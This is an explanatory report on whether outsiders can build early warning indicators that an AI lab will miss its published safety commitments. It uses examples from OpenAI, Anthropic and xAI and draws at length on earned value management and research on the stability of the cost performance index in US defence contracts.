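# Early warning signs that an AI lab's safety programme will miss its commitments

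## What would count as early warning of a missed safety commitment?

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work.

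Contractors on large defence programmes report figures meant to give people outside the company early warning of problems. The method, called earned value, is a running comparison of work planned, work done and money spent. AI labs don't routinely report an equivalent, but they do publish goals with dates, test results and occasional accounts of their own progress, and an outsider can try to build indicators from these. To judge whether such indicators work, we need some terms, first from AI and then from the study of warnings.

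A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main examples here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and run AI systems. Inside a lab, the compute that teams compete for is mostly time on specialised chips. Alignment research looks for ways to make models use their abilities as humans intend. A safety evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Labs report the results in a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model (Google calls it a model card).

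A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. It usually says that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the lab will put certain protections in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025. Eight of them had set conditions under which they would halt development.

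### Commitments and how labs miss them

In this report, a commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will do a specific thing by a date or when a condition is met. Most commitments in safety frameworks are conditional. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a useful source of dated ones, because it lists goals with target dates and logs changes to them.

A commitment does not have to be legally binding to meet the definition. Anthropic warns that its roadmap is subject to change, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the goals non-binding. They still count because the company has told the public what it will do and by when. Some commitments are now backed by law. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A general assurance that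 a company takes safety seriously does not count, because nobody could tell when the company had broken it.

A lab can miss a commitment in four ways.

- Late: xAI (2025), in the draft of its *Risk Management Framework*, dated 10 February, promised an updated version within three months, and the updated framework carries the date 20 August.
- Partial: Anthropic set out to prototype its key workflows under extreme security, physical controls included, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the work did not focus on the physical controls.
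- Redefined: in May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its framework so that one of its security standards, ASL-3, no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
- Dropped: in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, although, as GovAI points out, it lowered none of its existing protections.

How bad a miss looks depends on the baseline, the plan it is measured against. xAI's framework came a little over three months after the date in its own draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog The Midas Project, counts it as six months late because he measures from xAI's deadline under the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Similarly, the first phase of Anthropic's security prototype, an inventory of components with estimates of cost and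 time, was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May the company moved the date to 30 September so that the people involved could work on another security goal. It finished on 30 September, which met the new date but was four and a half months after the original one. The phase counts as late here, even though the reason for the delay may well have been good, because a miss depends on when the work was delivered and not on whether the lab chose wisely.

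Sometimes people disagree about whether a lab missed a commitment at all. Gallagher describes how OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with safeguards that OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report might not appear to meet its framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the stricter safeguards applied only to models with a further capability. Outside critics thought the wording was clear. No independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships, so every count of misses includes some judgement calls.

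### Leading and lagging indicators

The language of early warning comes largely from industries where a failure can kill people. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes leading indicators as routine checks that key safety actions happen as intended, such as the share of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule. Lagging indicators come from incidents and show that a safeguard has already failed. The HSE complained that too many companies relied on lagging indicators and so discovered their weaknesses only after something had gone wrong.

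In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) showed that the HSE guide uses the distinction between leading and lagging indicators in several inconsistent ways. For example, an alarm failure during a routine test is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition but a lagging one under its contrast between inputs and outcomes. Hopkins thought the label mattered little. He cared whether the events were frequent enough to yield a rate and whether they concerned the right hazard.

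His main case is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion occurred in March 2005. Leaks and other losses of containment there rose from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004. That count is a lagging indicator by most definitions, but it was also a good warning. BP's bonus scheme instead measured safety by personal injuries such as falls and cuts, which had almost no bearing on the danger of an explosion. The site's injury rate was a third of the industry average.

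The ambiguity is easier to avoid with safety commitments, because the outcome is whether the lab keeps the commitment. A leading indicator is a measurement that is available before anyone knows the outcome and that changes the probability of a miss. Kahn's article fails the first condition because it appeared after OpenAI had disbanded the team. A lab's total headcount meets the first condition but fails the second, unless labs that miss their commitments turn out to differ in headcount from labs that keep them. The same event can be both a lagging and a leading indicator, as when a safeguard's failure in a March test reflects past engineering and also gives early warning about a goal due in June.

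### Input, activity and result

Indicators also differ in whether they measure inputs, activity or results. Inputs are the resources a lab supplies, such as money, staff and compute. Activity is the work people do with those resources, such as running tests or writing reports. Results are any reduction in risk that follows.

People care about inputs and activity because they hope these will bring about the result they want, but either can be delivered in full without doing so. A lab could deliver every promised chip to a team whose research leads nowhere, or run every test in its framework and find that the model fails them. Hopkins uses alarms to make the point. A plant may test all of them on time and discover that many do not work, or fall behind on testing while every alarm works. He also asks readers to imagine that the Chinese coal industry, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners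 were dying each year, responded with more safety audits. If the death rate stayed the same, nobody would conclude that the mines had become safer.

Anthropic cut back one safety activity, possibly without changing risk at all. In February 2026 it committed to systematically checking its training data for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It ran the check, reported that it found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. In October it retired the whole goal. This counts as a dropped commitment under the definitions above, but the only evidence on whether it made anyone less safe is the company's own account.

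It is possible to build better measures of activity. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to borrow early-warning machinery from banking regulation, and one of the proposed measures counts the hours that experts spend red-teaming a model, which means attacking it to find its flaws. The hours carry weights:

weighted hours = sum over testers of (hours × independence × access)

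Independence is scored from just above 0 to 1. Access is scored 1.0 for a tester who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it queries from outside. So if two testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours of outside queries count the same as 200 hours with full access. The access weights are placeholders until someone runs a pilot. Mehta claims only that an untested model leaves more uncertainty, and concedes that a highly tested one is not always safer.

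Another weakness of activity measures is that managers can easily improve them. Hopkins observes that if a manager's bonus depends on how many workers have had safety training, the manager can in good conscience shorten the course and train more of them. Understating the rate of equipment failure, by contrast, requires some dishonesty.

All this would be a reason to measure results directly if that were practical, but the harms that safety frameworks address are rare or have never happened, so there is no rate to track. Test scores are a partial substitute, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, gives an example. xAI's deployment criterion for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one half on a benchmark called MASK,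 which the post says has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic kind of misalignment.

For rare disasters, Hopkins advises moving upstream from the harm only as far as needed to find events that can be counted. For AI labs, that will often mean measuring activity or inputs. These measures might predict very well whether a lab will keep a commitment without showing whether keeping it reduces any risk.

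### Judging an indicator

An indicator's value depends on four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of missed commitments that had a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of kept commitments that also had one. Lead time is the time between the warning and the miss. The base rate is the share of all commitments that labs miss.

How much lead time a warning needs depends on what someone could still do with it. Anthropic postponed its security inventory ten days before the original deadline, which left time to correct expectations but not much more. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so a warning about compute might need to come about three months ahead to influence the next round. The data source also limits how early a warning can come. An indicator based on system cards can change only when the lab releases a model, and the HSE found a similar problem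 with audits, which can be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline.

People most often forget the base rate, which here is the share of commitments that labs miss. If labs miss 40 of 100 commitments, an indicator with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% would flag 32 of the missed commitments and 18 of the kept ones. If labs miss only 10, the same indicator would flag 8 missed commitments and 27 kept ones.

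| | Labs miss 40 of 100 | Labs miss 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a miss | 32 | 8 |
| Warning, commitment kept | 18 | 27 |
| All warnings | 50 | 35 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 64% | 23% |
| Share of misses among commitments without a warning | 16% | 3% |

The general formula, with s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, is:

probability of a miss, given a warning = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

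The indicator is equally good in both columns, but the second has many more kept commitments. There, it correctly flags 80% of the 10 missed commitments, giving 8 correct warnings, and wrongly flags 30% of the 90 kept ones, giving 27 false warnings. So 77% of the warnings are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 30%.

A warning that is right 23% of the time is still informative, because it more than doubles the 10% estimate one would have made without it. That is ample reason to write to a lab and ask how the work is going, but poor grounds for a public accusation, which would be wrong about three times in four. Where misses are rare, cutting false alarms also helps more than catching the last few misses. With a base rate of 10%, halving the false-alarm rate to 15% raises the share of correct warnings from 23% to 37%, while increasing sensitivity to 100% raises it only to 27%.

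Estimating these rates requires a record of kept commitments as well as missed ones, and accounts of failure seldom include the kept ones. Hopkins cites research finding that warning signs preceded virtually every major accident. Taken at face value, this is a sensitivity near 100%, established in hindsight, but it doesn't show how often the same signs appeared and no accident followed. Studying only broken AI promises leaves the same gap. Anthropic, for example, finished an automated system for red-teaming its own safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. Any supposed warning sign that was also present in the months before that date should count as a false alarm.

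The other obstacle is the small number of misses. If an indicator gave warning of four misses out of five, its measured sensitivity is 80%, as in the example, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%.

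## How does earned value show whether a programme is on course?

Defence contracts are better for studying early warning signs than AI labs' promises, because there are far more of them and contractors report on them in a standard way. *EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) uses data from a Pentagon database of figures from earned value reports on more than 500 contracts, some from as early as 1971.

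Suppose a company has a $100 million contract to build a radar in 30 months. It planned to spend $40 million in the first year and has spent $37.5 million. Nobody can tell from the accounts alone whether the company saved money or just did less work. Earned value management supplies the missing information by putting a dollar value on the work the company has finished.

### Building the baseline

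The contractor starts by breaking the job into work packages. Shepherd (2010), in *Effective earned value management*, compares a work package to a small contract. Each package has its own dates and its own charge number, to which staff book their costs until the work is finished and the manager closes the package. Packages are grouped into control accounts, and the manager of each account agrees to deliver a defined piece of work within a set time and budget.

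Once every package has a budget and dates, the contractor adds up the budgets of all the work due by the end of each month. These running totals form the baseline, which rises from zero to the full budget, called the budget at completion.

The radar has ten packages. Each has a budget of $10 million and should take three months, and the team does them one after another. The baseline therefore rises by $10 million every three months and reaches $100 million in month 30. Real programmes usually have an S-shaped baseline, because work starts slowly, speeds up and then tapers off.

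A bad baseline makes every later figure unreliable, so the government and the contractor have to review it together within 180 days of the contract's award. Under the Department of War's current rules, set out in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*, they check that the baseline covers all the work, the tasks are in a sensible order and the resources are adequate.

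### Measuring progress

After twelve months the team should have finished four packages. It has finished three, and has spent $37.5 million on them. That gives three numbers, in millions of dollars:

- Planned value is the budget for all the work due by now, which is 40.
- Earned value is the budget for the work the team has actually done, which is 30.
- Actual cost is what that work cost, which is 37.5.

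A package earns its budget and no more. When the team finishes a $10 million package it earns $10 million, whether the work cost $8 million or $15 million. This is what makes it possible to compare earned value with the other two numbers:

cost performance index (CPI) = earned value / actual cost = 30 / 37.5 = 0.80

schedule performance index (SPI) = earned value / planned value = 30 / 40 = 0.75

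So each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and the team has done three-quarters of the work that was due. The project is late and has overspent on the work done, although it appeared to have saved $2.5 million. One index can also be above 1 while the other is below it. A team that is short of staff might do its work cheaply but slowly, which would give a CPI above 1 and an SPI below 1.

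Contractors also report the differences, which they call variances. The cost variance is 30 − 37.5 = −7.5, or −25% of earned value, meaning that the work so far has cost a quarter more than its budget. The schedule variance is 30 − 40 = −10, which is confusing because it expresses a delay in dollars. Percent complete is earned value divided by the budget at completion, so the contract is 30% complete.

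Actual cost measures an input and earned value measures activity, so neither shows whether the radar will work unless finishing a work package requires passing a test.

### Forecasting the final cost

An estimate at completion forecasts a contract's final cost while work is under way. It adds the money already spent to a guess at the cost of the remaining work, which is budgeted at $70 million in the example. The forecasts differ only in that guess.

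| Assumption about the remaining work | Calculation | Final cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| It will cost what the plan said | 37.5 + 70 | 107.5 |
| It will overrun at the same rate as the work so far | 37.5 + 70 / 0.80 | 125 |
| It will overrun at the same rate, and lateness will add to the cost | 37.5 + 70 / (0.80 × 0.75) | about 154 |

Contractors have an obvious reason to prefer the lowest forecast. Shepherd imagines one arguing that changing requirements caused the early trouble, and that the rest will go to plan now that the requirements have settled. This could be true, but if the same changes also affect the detailed design, building and testing, the programme may have no chance of finishing as planned.

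The middle forecast is the budget divided by the CPI, 100 / 0.80. Christensen and Templin describe it as a reasonable lower bound on the final cost of a defence contract. After Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the Navy's A-12 programme in 1991, the Pentagon began requiring an explanation whenever a contractor's own estimate was below this figure.

The highest forecast adds a penalty for being late, on the assumption that a team trying to catch up will pay for overtime and extra staff. It does this by multiplying the cost and schedule indices, which is a rule of thumb. A team at 75% of its planned progress may not need a third more money for the remaining work, and a customer who accepts late delivery may avoid much of the expense.

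Another way to test a contractor's optimism is to calculate how efficient the team would have to become. This is the to-complete performance index:

to-complete index = remaining work / remaining money = (100 − 30) / (100 − 37.5) = 1.12

To finish on budget, the team would have to get $1.12 of planned work from every remaining dollar. It has managed 80 cents so far, so it would have to improve by 40%. The same calculation works for any other target. If the contractor forecasts a final cost of $110 million, $72.5 million is left to spend and the index is 0.97, which is still about a fifth better than the team's record.

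Shepherd points out that all forecasts of this type assume that the rest of the baseline is about as accurate as the completed part and that the team will keep working at the same efficiency. He calls earned value a trailing indicator because the team has already spent extra money on a problem by the time it appears in the figures. The figures do lag behind individual problems, but they can still be a leading indicator of the final cost because they are available years before that cost is known.

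Earned value figures are not available from the first day. Christensen and Templin analysed contracts only from 20% completion onwards because earlier data were often missing or unreliable. Some contractors took more than a year to set up a baseline or show that their system met the government's criteria.

### Why the schedule index recovers on a late project

The SPI has a serious flaw that appears towards the end of a late project. If the radar team keeps taking four months over each package instead of three, it will finish in month 40, ten months late. Planned value stops rising at $100 million in month 30, but earned value keeps rising until it also reaches $100 million in month 40. The SPI is then 100 / 100 = 1.00, the same as if the radar had been finished on time.

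Earned schedule corrects this by measuring progress in months instead of dollars. It is the point in the plan by which the team should have done the work it has now done. In month 12 the team has earned $30 million, and the baseline reached $30 million in month 9, so the earned schedule is nine months. A time-based index follows:

time-based SPI = earned schedule / time elapsed = 9 / 12 = 0.75

| Month | Planned value | Earned value | SPI | Earned schedule (months) | Time-based SPI |
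|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 24 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 30 | 0.75 |

Both indices give the same warning at first. From month 30 the ordinary SPI rises even though the team is working no faster, while the time-based SPI stays at 0.75. With an S-shaped baseline, this false recovery usually begins before the planned finish, because planned value is already levelling off.

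When earned value falls between the baseline's planned values for two months, the analyst interpolates. If the team had earned $32 million, it would have passed the planned value for month 9 ($30 million) but not month 10 ($33.3 million). The earned schedule would be 9 + (32 − 30) / (33.3 − 30), or about 9.6 months.

Earned schedule also gives a forecast finish date. Dividing the planned duration by the time-based index gives 30 / 0.75 = 40 months, a forecast already available in month 12.

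Both indices still weight tasks by their budgets, which can hide the delay that matters most. If the team is waiting for a cheap component and meanwhile does expensive work that is not yet urgent, earned value can look healthy while the delivery date slips. Detecting this requires a schedule that records which tasks depend on which.

### Crediting unfinished work

So far every package has been either finished or not started. Suppose the $37.5 million also covers some work on a fourth package, which is unfinished. The contractor then needs a rule for how much of that package's $10 million budget to credit.

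Under the 0/100 rule, a package earns nothing until the team finishes it. Under the 50/50 rule, it earns half its budget when work starts and the other half at the end. Weighted milestones divide the budget among agreed steps, for example 20% for an approved design, 50% for a built unit and 30% for a passed test. The last option is percent complete, in which the manager estimates how much of the work the team has done. If the design has approval and the manager thinks the package is 80% done, the four rules give these results:

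| Rule | Credit for the open package | Earned value | SPI | CPI | CPI forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | 0 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 125 |
| Weighted milestones | 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 117 |
| 50/50 | 5 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 107 |
| Percent complete | 8 | 38 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 99 |

The same contract is forecast to overrun by 25% under one rule and to make a small saving under another. No rule suits every case. The 0/100 rule is hard to game, but it makes a team look worse than it is when much of its money has gone into unfinished work, so it suits packages that last only a month or two. The 50/50 rule lets a manager earn credit by opening packages early. A percent-complete estimate can be the most accurate if the manager is honest and well informed, but it is an opinion from someone whose own measured performance depends on it. Weighted milestones are often a good compromise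 for long packages if someone outside the team can confirm each one.

The choice of rule matters less when packages are short. If the radar had a hundred packages of $1 million each and only one was open, the results under different rules could differ by at most $1 million.

Programme management, administration and technical support continue for as long as the programme does and have no finished product. Contractors classify such work as level of effort. It earns its planned value simply because time passes, so its SPI is always 1.00 and it cannot show slippage. It can still show a cost overrun.

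Level of effort also makes delays in other work look smaller. If half of the $40 million planned for the radar's first year were level of effort, that half would earn its $20 million automatically, and the other half, with an SPI of 0.75 as before, would earn $15 million. The overall SPI would be 35 / 40, or 0.88, although the measurable work was just as late. A research team whose plan consisted only of a budget and a headcount would also be level of effort, and its SPI would be 1.00 however little it discovered.

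### Who has to use it

The US Department of Defense introduced the main requirements for earned value in 1967 as the Cost/Schedule Control System Criteria. The criteria set minimum standards for contractors' own management systems, and Shepherd lists two aims: effective internal control of cost and schedule, and timely figures that the government could audit. An industry association later reduced the 35 criteria to 32, and in 1999 the department replaced its criteria with an industry standard, EIA-748. A new edition in February 2026 cut the number of guidelines to 27, according to *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)*, a summary of recent changes by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates.

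The Pentagon has also narrowed the requirement. Since 1 February 2026, it has applied to cost and incentive contracts worth $50 million or more, up from $20 million. Under these contracts, what the government pays depends at least partly on the contractor's costs or performance. Earned value is optional below $50 million, and from $100 million the contractor also needs a system that the government has found compliant. The new thresholds come from a deviation that overrides the permanent rule until formal rules are ready. The May edition of that permanent rule, DFARS's *234.201 Policy* (2026), still gave thresholds of $20 million and $50 million. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, has announced the first of three batches of proposed rules for the wider overhaul of federal contracting.

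According to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*, Congress's 2026 defence authorisation act also raised the total cost at which a purchase counts as a "major system" from $540 million to $1.3 billion. This takes many purchases out of the federal earned value requirement.

The Pentagon discourages earned value on firm-fixed-price contracts, where the price stays the same whatever the work costs, and programme managers need a waiver to use it. These contracts are becoming more common. The White House made fixed price the federal default on 30 April 2026, according to *Insights*, the commentary page of the consultancy EA3 Global. *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon* (Crowder, 2026) examines how the change shifts the risk of overruns to contractors. The government has less need to watch costs it will not pay, but without earned value it loses a source of warning about late delivery.

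Contracts primarily for software are exempt altogether, so the defence work that most resembles an AI lab's falls outside the requirement.

### What the method presupposes

Earned value needs a defined scope, but software teams often decide what to build as they go. If the radar turned out to need twelve packages instead of ten, three finished packages would be 25% of the job, not 30%, and the original $125 million forecast would be too low even if the team's efficiency never changed.

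The contractor also has to put dates on the planned work. Without them there is no planned value, so the SPI and earned schedule can't be calculated, though the CPI still can. The dates have to stay fixed, because a contractor who can move them freely can hide a delay.

Earned value requires an objective test of whether work is complete. The open radar package earned from $0 to $8 million depending on the crediting rule, and an outsider could have checked the approved design but not the manager's estimate of 80%. Packages that end in a delivered part or a passed test are easy to credit, but a package called "improve reliability" is not, unless someone has said in advance how much improvement is enough.

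Finally, costs have to be recorded honestly. In its guide to the standard, DoD (2019) asks for data that are "timely, accurate, reliable, and auditable". If the radar company booked $7.5 million of its staff's time to a different contract, actual cost would fall to $30 million and the CPI would rise from 0.80 to 1.00, with no change in the work.

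## How early do earned value figures predict a defence overrun, and how reliably?

By the early 1990s, Pentagon officials believed that defence contracts almost never recovered from early overspending. Two of the department's senior analysts, Wayne Abba and Gary Christle, had studied data on more than 500 completed contracts. They concluded that once a contract is 15% complete, its final overrun will be at least as large as its overrun to date, and larger as a percentage. If they were right, officials could use earned value to predict an overrun years before a contract ended.

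Christensen, in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*, calls this a casual review and tests the claim on 64 completed contracts. These finished 18% over budget on average, ranging from 3% under to 109% over. He compared the average overrun at each 10% stage of completion with the average final overrun. The final overrun was significantly larger than the overrun at every stage from 10% to 70% complete, in dollars and as a percentage. The average overrun grew by about two percentage points for every 10% of the work.

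The dollar result is less impressive than it looks, because a dollar overrun can grow even when performance stays the same. A team that overspends by 10% on everything will be $2 million over after $20 million of planned work and $10 million over after $100 million. The percentage result does show that performance got worse, but only on average. It doesn't show how many contracts recovered, or how many looked healthy at 15% complete and overran later.

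### The 20% rule

Later researchers focused on the cumulative cost performance index (CPI), which covers all work since the contract began. Their findings became the well-known rule of thumb that a contract's CPI hardly changes once the contract is 20% complete.

The cost performance index (CPI) stability rule began with Christensen and Payne (1992), who used 26 cost reports from seven aircraft programmes. According to *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015), Christensen and Payne tried two definitions of stability. The first required the gap between the highest and lowest CPI over the rest of the contract to be less than 0.20, and every contract met it from 20% complete. The second required the CPI to stay within 10% of its value at the starting point. By that definition, the contracts were not all stable until 50% complete.

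Christensen and Heise (1993), in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, applied the 0.20 range to 155 contracts from 44 programmes, whose products ranged from satellites to torpedoes. From 20% complete, 134 contracts (86%) were stable, and from 50% complete, 153 were. They reported stability from the 20% point "with a 95 percent confidence interval". That interval is for the average range, which was 0.115 give or take 0.012, but readers could easily take it to mean that at least 95% of the contracts were stable. Christensen made a similar mistake in 2002, when he and Templin wrote that the range had been under 0.20 for every contract.

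The 21 contracts that were not yet stable at 20% matter most for early warning. Christensen and Heise fitted a trend line to each contract's CPI, and the line sloped downwards for 20 of these 21. So when the rule failed, the early figures had nearly always been too optimistic.

Christensen and Templin applied a stricter limit to 240 contracts. They tested whether the average change in the cost performance index (CPI) between 20% complete and the end, in either direction, was less than 0.10. They also split the contracts at the end of 1991 to see whether cost control had improved since the Navy's A-12 aircraft was cancelled about a year earlier.

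| Contracts | Number | Average CPI at 20% complete | Average final CPI | Average change, up or down | Implied CPI of the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by the end of 1991 | 147 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.085 | 0.94 |
| Under way at the end of 1991 | 41 | 0.990 | 0.896 | 0.117 | 0.88 |
| Started after 1991 | 52 | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.067 | 0.96 |

The last column is approximated from the two average CPIs. The first and third groups met the 0.10 limit, but the second did not. The averages at 20% complete are more informative than the test. In the first two groups the average CPI was at least 0.99, so the typical early report gave almost no sign of trouble, yet the 41 contracts in the second group finished 14% over budget on average.

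Christensen and Templin suggest that the A-12 scandal and later reforms may have improved the newest contracts. Their sampling could also explain much of the difference. Contracts in the third group had to start after 1991 and be at least 80% complete by the time of the study, at most about ten years later, which excluded the longest ones. Long contracts are also more likely than short ones to be under way on any given date, which would put more of them in the second group.

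### What a stable index proves

A cumulative index is bound to become steadier as work proceeds. Mosaic Projects' *The CPI Stability Myth* points out that a work package's cost and earned value can no longer change once a team closes it, and closed packages make up a growing share of the total. Christensen and Heise gave the same reason for their own result.

Consider a $100 million contract that is exactly on budget at 20% complete. Its CPI is 1.0. The team then does all the remaining work at a CPI of 0.8:

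final CPI = 100 / (20 / 1.0 + 80 / 0.8) = 100 / 120 = 0.83

The contract costs $120 million, a 20% overrun that nobody could have seen in the figures at 20% complete. Yet its CPI still counts as stable under the 0.20 range, because it has fallen by only 0.17.

This contract would fail the stricter limit of 0.10, but both limits become easier to meet as the work goes on. The next table shows the largest overrun on the remaining work that each limit would allow for a contract that has been exactly on budget so far.

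| Work complete | Overrun on remaining work allowed by the 0.20 limit | Overrun on remaining work allowed by the 0.10 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 125% | 56% |

A team halfway through a contract could spend 50% more than budgeted on all the remaining work and still have a stable CPI by the looser definition, so it is not surprising that 99% of Christensen and Heise's contracts passed at that point.

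Calculating the CPI separately for each three-month period removes the steadying effect of past work. After the halfway point, only 6% of contracts stayed within the 0.20 range. The average gap between a contract's best and worst three months was more than 1. With six-month periods, 32% of contracts were stable. Some of this variation is probably accounting noise, since costs and progress don't always enter the records in the same month. Even so, a team's efficiency in one quarter was a poor predictor of its efficiency in the next.

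A better test of early warning is whether the contracts that look worst at 20% complete also finish worst. Christensen and Templin did not report this correlation, but it can be worked out from their standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary. For the 147 older contracts, the standard deviation of the percentage overrun was 12.0 at 20% complete and 13.2 at the end, and that of the change between them was 13.5:

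correlation = (12.0² + 13.2² − 13.5²) / (2 × 12.0 × 13.2) = 0.43

A correlation of 1 would mean that the early overrun predicted the final one exactly, and 0 would mean that it was no help in a straight-line forecast. The correlation of 0.43 means that the early figures account for less than a fifth of the variation in final overruns. It is about the same for the 41 contracts under way at the end of 1991, but only 0.28 for those that started later. So the figures at 20% complete do give a warning, but a much weaker one than the word "stability" suggests.

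### Later tests

Henderson and Zwikael challenged the rule in 2008 with data on small construction and technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia (45 projects, by Petter and colleagues' count). They treated a project's CPI as stable once it stayed within 0.10 of its final value, and most of the projects did not reach that point until very late, often when more than 80% complete. They also re-examined charts from an unpublished Pentagon study and concluded that the rule did not hold for defence contracts in general either.

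Petter and colleagues tried to settle the argument by applying the rival definitions to the same 209 defence contracts, which ran between 1987 and 2012.

| Work complete | CPI range under 0.20 | CPI within 0.10 of its final value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% of contracts | 40% of contracts |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% |
| 75% | 99% | 92% |

At 20% complete, the rule holds for five contracts in six under one definition and for little more than half under the other. Petter and colleagues recommend the second definition, partly because it is easier to use while a contract is still running. A manager who knows only that the CPI will stay within a range of 0.20 can't tell whether today's value is at the top or bottom of that range.

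Petter and colleagues also tested the time-based schedule index. At 20% complete it was about as stable as the CPI, with 58% of contracts within 0.10 of the final value, but after that it settled more slowly. Four-fifths of contracts had a stable schedule index by 75% complete, whereas the CPI reached that share by 55%. Development contracts had less stable CPIs than production contracts when they used the range definition, but not when they compared the CPI with its final value.

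Outside weapons programmes, *Cost performance index stability* (Clayson, Thal and White, 2018) examined 136 projects to clean up contaminated sites for a US federal agency. The CPI did not settle until 41% of the way through a project's duration.

The CPI is used to forecast the final cost, so some researchers looked for the point from which that forecast stayed within 10% of the final figure. In 1996 Christensen found that the CPI forecast reached this point when contracts were 50% complete, or 60% for development contracts. A forecast that combined the cost and schedule indices was within 10% from the start of the contract.

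That advantage has since shrunk. *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2019) repeated the earlier analysis, starting with 451 more recent contracts. The CPI forecast became reliable at 55% complete, close to Christensen's result, but the combined forecast now took until 50%. Kim and colleagues think this is because reported schedule indices are higher on modern contracts. When the schedule index is close to 1, multiplying the CPI by it barely changes it.

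The latest results are the least encouraging. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 development efforts that lasted at least five years. The average forecast error across these efforts fell within 10% of the final cost only at about 70% complete, and neither the combined index nor earned schedule did significantly better than the CPI. If work proceeded evenly, a six-year programme would reach that point with less than two years to go. Because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the average, an individual programme's forecast could still be more than 10% out at that point.

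One reason early forecasts are poor may be that most cost growth comes late. According to the Defense Acquisition Research Journal (2023), an average of 85% of the cost growth in 21 completed aircraft programmes occurred in the second half of the planned development schedule. A formula that projects past efficiency forward cannot anticipate kinds of problems the team has not yet met.

The next table lists when each study found the figures reliable. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies that found them reliable early mostly used looser tests.

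| Study | Sample | Test | Work complete when passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen | 64 defence contracts | Average overrun no longer shrinks | 10% |
| Christensen and Payne | 7 aircraft programmes | CPI range under 0.20 | 20% |
| Christensen and Payne | 7 aircraft programmes | CPI stays within 10% | 50% |
| Christensen and Heise | 155 defence contracts | CPI range under 0.20 | 20% (for 86% of contracts) |
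| Christensen (1996) | Defence contracts | CPI forecast within 10% of final cost | 50%; development contracts 60% |
| Christensen and Templin | 240 defence contracts | Average change in CPI under 0.10 | 20%, except contracts under way at the end of 1991 |
| Henderson and Zwikael | 45 small commercial projects | CPI within 0.10 of final value | Often after 80% |
| Petter and colleagues | 209 defence contracts | CPI within 0.10 of final value | 55% (for 81% of contracts) |
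| Clayson and colleagues | 136 clean-up projects | CPI stability | 41% of duration |
| Kim and colleagues | Drawn from 451 defence contracts | CPI forecast within 10% of final cost | 55% |
| Vuu and colleagues | 27 long development efforts | Forecast within 10% of final cost | About 70% |

### The CPI forecast as a floor

The CPI forecast is often wrong, and its errors are usually underestimates. Christensen and Rees, in *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost*, tested it on 52 contracts that started after 1991. On average, the forecast was 10.7% below the final cost at 20% complete and 4.7% below at 50%. By 70%, the bias had disappeared. The early shortfall was largest for Air Force contracts, at 18.5%. It was 14.6% for development contracts and 2.5% for fixed-price contracts, though the fixed-price shortfall could have been chance.

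This makes the forecast more useful for rejecting optimistic estimates than for predicting the cost, and it supports the Pentagon's rule that lower estimates need an explanation. To finish for less than the forecast, a contractor would have to beat its own record, and most teams do worse than theirs.

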